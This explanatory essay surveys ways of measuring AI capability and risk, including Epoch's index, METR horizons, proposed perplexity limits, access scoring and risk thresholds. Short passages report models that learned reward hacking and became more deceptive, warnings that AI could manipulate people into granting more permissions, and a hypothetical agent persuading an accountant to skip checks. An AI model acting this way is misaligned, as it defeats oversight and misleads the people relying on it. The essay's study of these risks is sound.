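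### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Astra and Fable scores come from Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch gives each AI model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that the model's score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. In the simplest case, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, a model one unit below scores 27%, and a model two units above scores 88%. Epoch then looks for the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together.

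The spacing between models' scores depends on the curve used to fit the results, and a different curve might fit about as well but space the models differently. The zero point is also arbitrary, so a model that scores 160 isn't twice as capable as one that scores 80.

In November 2026, Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it later that month. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Models without this ability have improved by about 6 points a year. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 137 at the start of that period. If the best score had risen 14 points a year from there, it would have reached about 167 by November 2026, so Fable 5.2 was roughly six months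 ahead of the trend.

Epoch AI also found that growth in the top score sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. The two results seem to support each other, and reasoning models are an obvious explanation, but some of the acceleration could come from a change in the tests. Many of the benchmarks that researchers have added since 2024 test mathematics, programming and long chains of reasoning, which are what reasoning models do best.

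A high score also doesn't show that a model can do a job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial in which Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon has a true zero, so an eight-hour horizon is twice as long as a four-hour one, but it is much less clear whether it represents twice as much capability. At a 50% success rate, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this one update would have added more capability than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the increase was 1.3 doublings, which seems much more like an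 ordinary update.

The horizon has grown exponentially, while the growth of Epoch's index has been closer to linear. Both largely reflect the same progress, because the index roughly follows the logarithm of the horizon. Neither graph can show which kind of growth to use in a takeoff equation.

METR has also been running out of tasks that are long enough. An Anthropic essay reposted by 53AI reports that METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon to be "at least" 16 hours, close to the most it could measure without new tasks. *My picture of the present in AI* describes METR's older benchmark as mostly saturated at 50% reliability. If two models complete nearly every task, the test can't show how far apart they are, and forecasters lose a way to measure progress just when it may be speeding up.

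Ord compares the time horizon to the mean time between failures. A system with an infinite horizon would never fail at the kinds of task in the benchmark, however long they are, but it might still be poor at learning on the job, learning from a few examples, or having original ideas. Another system might also solve much harder problems of the same kind with far less computing power.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

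These problems have practical importance because OpenAI's leaders called for limits on superintelligence in November 2026, and setting such limits requires a way to measure capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki argues that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text, and that later methods mostly put this intelligence to use.

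Suppose a model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three words that come next in a passage. Their product is 1/64, the same as if the model had given each word a probability of 1/4. Its perplexity is therefore 4, as if it were choosing at random among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.39 in this example.

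OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave to the correct next piece of code rose only from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the mathematics model. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or a probability of about 50%.

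The loss has recently been falling much faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. The loss would take more than three years to fall from 0.76 to 0.69 at the old rate, but less than six months at the new one.

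Ord suspects that the shape of this curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. Critics also point out that companies now train their models more heavily on code, which could lower the loss on code without making the models better at anything else. Ivanov tested this on downloadable models and found that code, web pages and other kinds of text gave similar results.

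Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would agree on common limits and cross each one only after reaching a set milestone in monitoring AI behaviour. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that neither of OpenAI's essays on the subject provides for outside checks.

### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan answered on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and showing how much they leave out. They don't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The Chinese technology writer 极客慢生活 (2026) reports in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* that the table compares the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on an index Anthropic uses internally.

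| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that banned models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. Similarly, the score for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet rose from 130 to 140 between versions 3.5 and 3.7, while the loss hardly changed.

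Kaplan calls the measure an excellent research tool for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects that companies under a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. A model that earns rewards by exploiting mistakes in its tests can learn to cheat, and Anthropic found in 2025 that models that learned to cheat at programming tasks also became more deceptive in other situations. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to another of Kaplan's concerns, that companies could spend the delay finding better ways to train models.

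The measure is also easy to game, because a company that wants to stay under the limit needs its model to score badly. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An inspector would notice a missing letter but might miss a subtler trick.

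Companies' figures are also hard to compare. Anthropic and OpenAI each use their own private code, and one company's code may be easier to predict. Models also differ in how they divide text into pieces, called tokens. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a file, so that each has a total loss of 80. If one divides the file into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0, even though they predict the file equally well.

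An outside tester could solve most of the comparison problem by running every model on the same secret text and dividing the loss by the number of characters. That would not address Kaplan's argument about reinforcement learning, which is therefore more serious. Mowshowitz calls perplexity useful despite such problems, and thinks that changes within one company's models matter most at first. A perplexity limit also has an advantage over a limit on computing power, which a company could get around by training more efficiently. Ivanov estimates that a perplexity limit could cut the speed of progress by at most half, with a range from a quarter to nearly two thirds. A cut of that size would still be substantial.

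Deciding where to put the limit is harder. In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. OpenAI can say in hindsight that mathematical breakthroughs began at about 0.76, but regulators would need to know in advance at what level a model could, for example, take over a company's computers.

### Can access be scored?

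Access to action has had much less attention from people who build measurements. The most useful starting point comes from Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Their report on loss of control sets aside AI systems' capabilities and tendencies, which researchers don't yet understand well enough, and concentrates on three things that people outside the system decide:

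- Deployment context is what people use the system for and where they use it.
- Affordances are the resources and opportunities the system has for affecting the world.
- Permissions are what people authorise it to do with those affordances.

For example, an AI agent's connection to a customer database is an affordance. Its permissions might let it read the records but not change them. If the database belongs to a hospital, that deployment context makes mistakes more serious.

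Stix and colleagues suggest asking whether the context is high-stakes, as in the armed forces or AI research itself, and whether one failure could set off others. For each affordance, they would ask whether the task needs it and how much harm each action it allows could do. They recommend granting only the permissions the task requires. They also warn that future AI systems may manipulate people into granting them more affordances and permissions.

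They don't estimate risk in numbers, but someone could use the same three headings to do so. Suppose an AI agent buys supplies for a company. It can make payments (an affordance) of up to £500 each, 20 times a day (a permission), and an accountant checks the payments every five working days (part of the context). The most it could lose between checks is 500 × 20 × 5 = £50,000. Raising the payment limit to £5,000 would increase that to £500,000, and checking every day would then reduce it to £100,000.

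This is better than scoring access from 0 to 1 because the result has a unit. If the agent has a 1% chance of misusing its full access in a given week, the expected loss is £500 a week, and the company can compare that with the cost of an extra check.

However, the method works only for routes that someone has thought of. If the agent can also send email, it might persuade the accountant to raise the limit or skip a check, so access to both email and payments is more dangerous than access to either alone. Some losses are also hard to price. An agent that controls a power grid could cause failures in hospitals and water systems that the grid company has never studied.

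An access score also goes out of date. Stix and colleagues expect AI systems to get wider permissions in more sensitive places because of economic and strategic pressure, until some have, or could get, enough access to cause a loss of control. A malfunction could then be enough to cause one, even if researchers had worked out how to give AI safe goals.

### From test scores to the probability of harm

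Estimating risk requires connecting a model's test results to what would happen in the world. SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, has tried this for cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Its researchers choose a type of attacker and victim, break the attack into steps, and estimate how many attackers there are, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. They ask experts how each figure would change if attackers had an AI model with a given score on a test of hacking skills. Finally, they repeatedly draw random values from the experts' ranges and combine them to estimate the risk.

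As an invented example, suppose that without AI, 10 criminal groups each attack 20 companies a year, succeed 5% of the time and do £1 million of damage per success. The expected damage is £10 million a year. Suppose also that experts expect a model that can solve the test's moderately hard problems to raise the number of groups to 12, the attacks per group to 25 and the success rate to 8%. The expected damage becomes 12 × 25 × 0.08 × £1 million, or £24 million a year. The higher success rate accounts for more of the increase than either of the other changes, so a defender would examine that first.

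SaferAI built nine models of this kind, which generally suggested that AI makes attacks faster and more effective, and allows them to hit a wider range of targets. How AI helped varied by type of attack.

The crucial step in SaferAI's method, converting a test score into a success rate, still relies on an expert's guess. It might be better to ask experts about the risk directly. Someone who investigates ransomware knows how criminals use AI and where they get stuck, and a test score could distract from that knowledge. But SaferAI's method allows a company to update the estimate as soon as it has tested a new model, without consulting the experts again. This advantage disappears once models solve every problem in the test, because the score then can't rise even if the models become more dangerous.

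People could decide how far to trust each kind of forecast about common crimes by comparing it with insurers' records. No such records exist for catastrophes that have never happened, so people can't check either method's forecasts of them this way.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

AI companies have mostly avoided this difficulty by setting thresholds for capability rather than risk. Under a capability threshold, a company might need stronger safeguards once its model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended networks. A risk threshold would instead limit the probability of a certain amount of damage, as the AI Futures Project's proposed cap of 1% a month does for existential risk.

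In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those. A company can test a model's hacking skills before release, but the probability of a billion-pound attack also depends on criminals, police and the victims' defences, which the company doesn't control and knows little about.

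Practice in late 2026 still follows this pattern. The European Union's code of practice calls for developers to define risk levels by what their models can do, and makes estimates of the risk itself optional. Pachocki's proposal likewise combines a limit on capability with a milestone for monitoring, but doesn't specify how much risk would remain once a company had reached both.

Capability thresholds are easier to enforce, but many of these arguments began by multiplying capability by real-world action, and the thresholds leave out action. A company could connect an unchanged model to a payment system or a power grid, and the risk would rise while the model stayed below every threshold. Rules for permissions could cover part of that gap, for example by requiring a company to repeat its risk assessment whenever it gave a model a new tool or removed a human check, as well as when it trained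 a stronger model.
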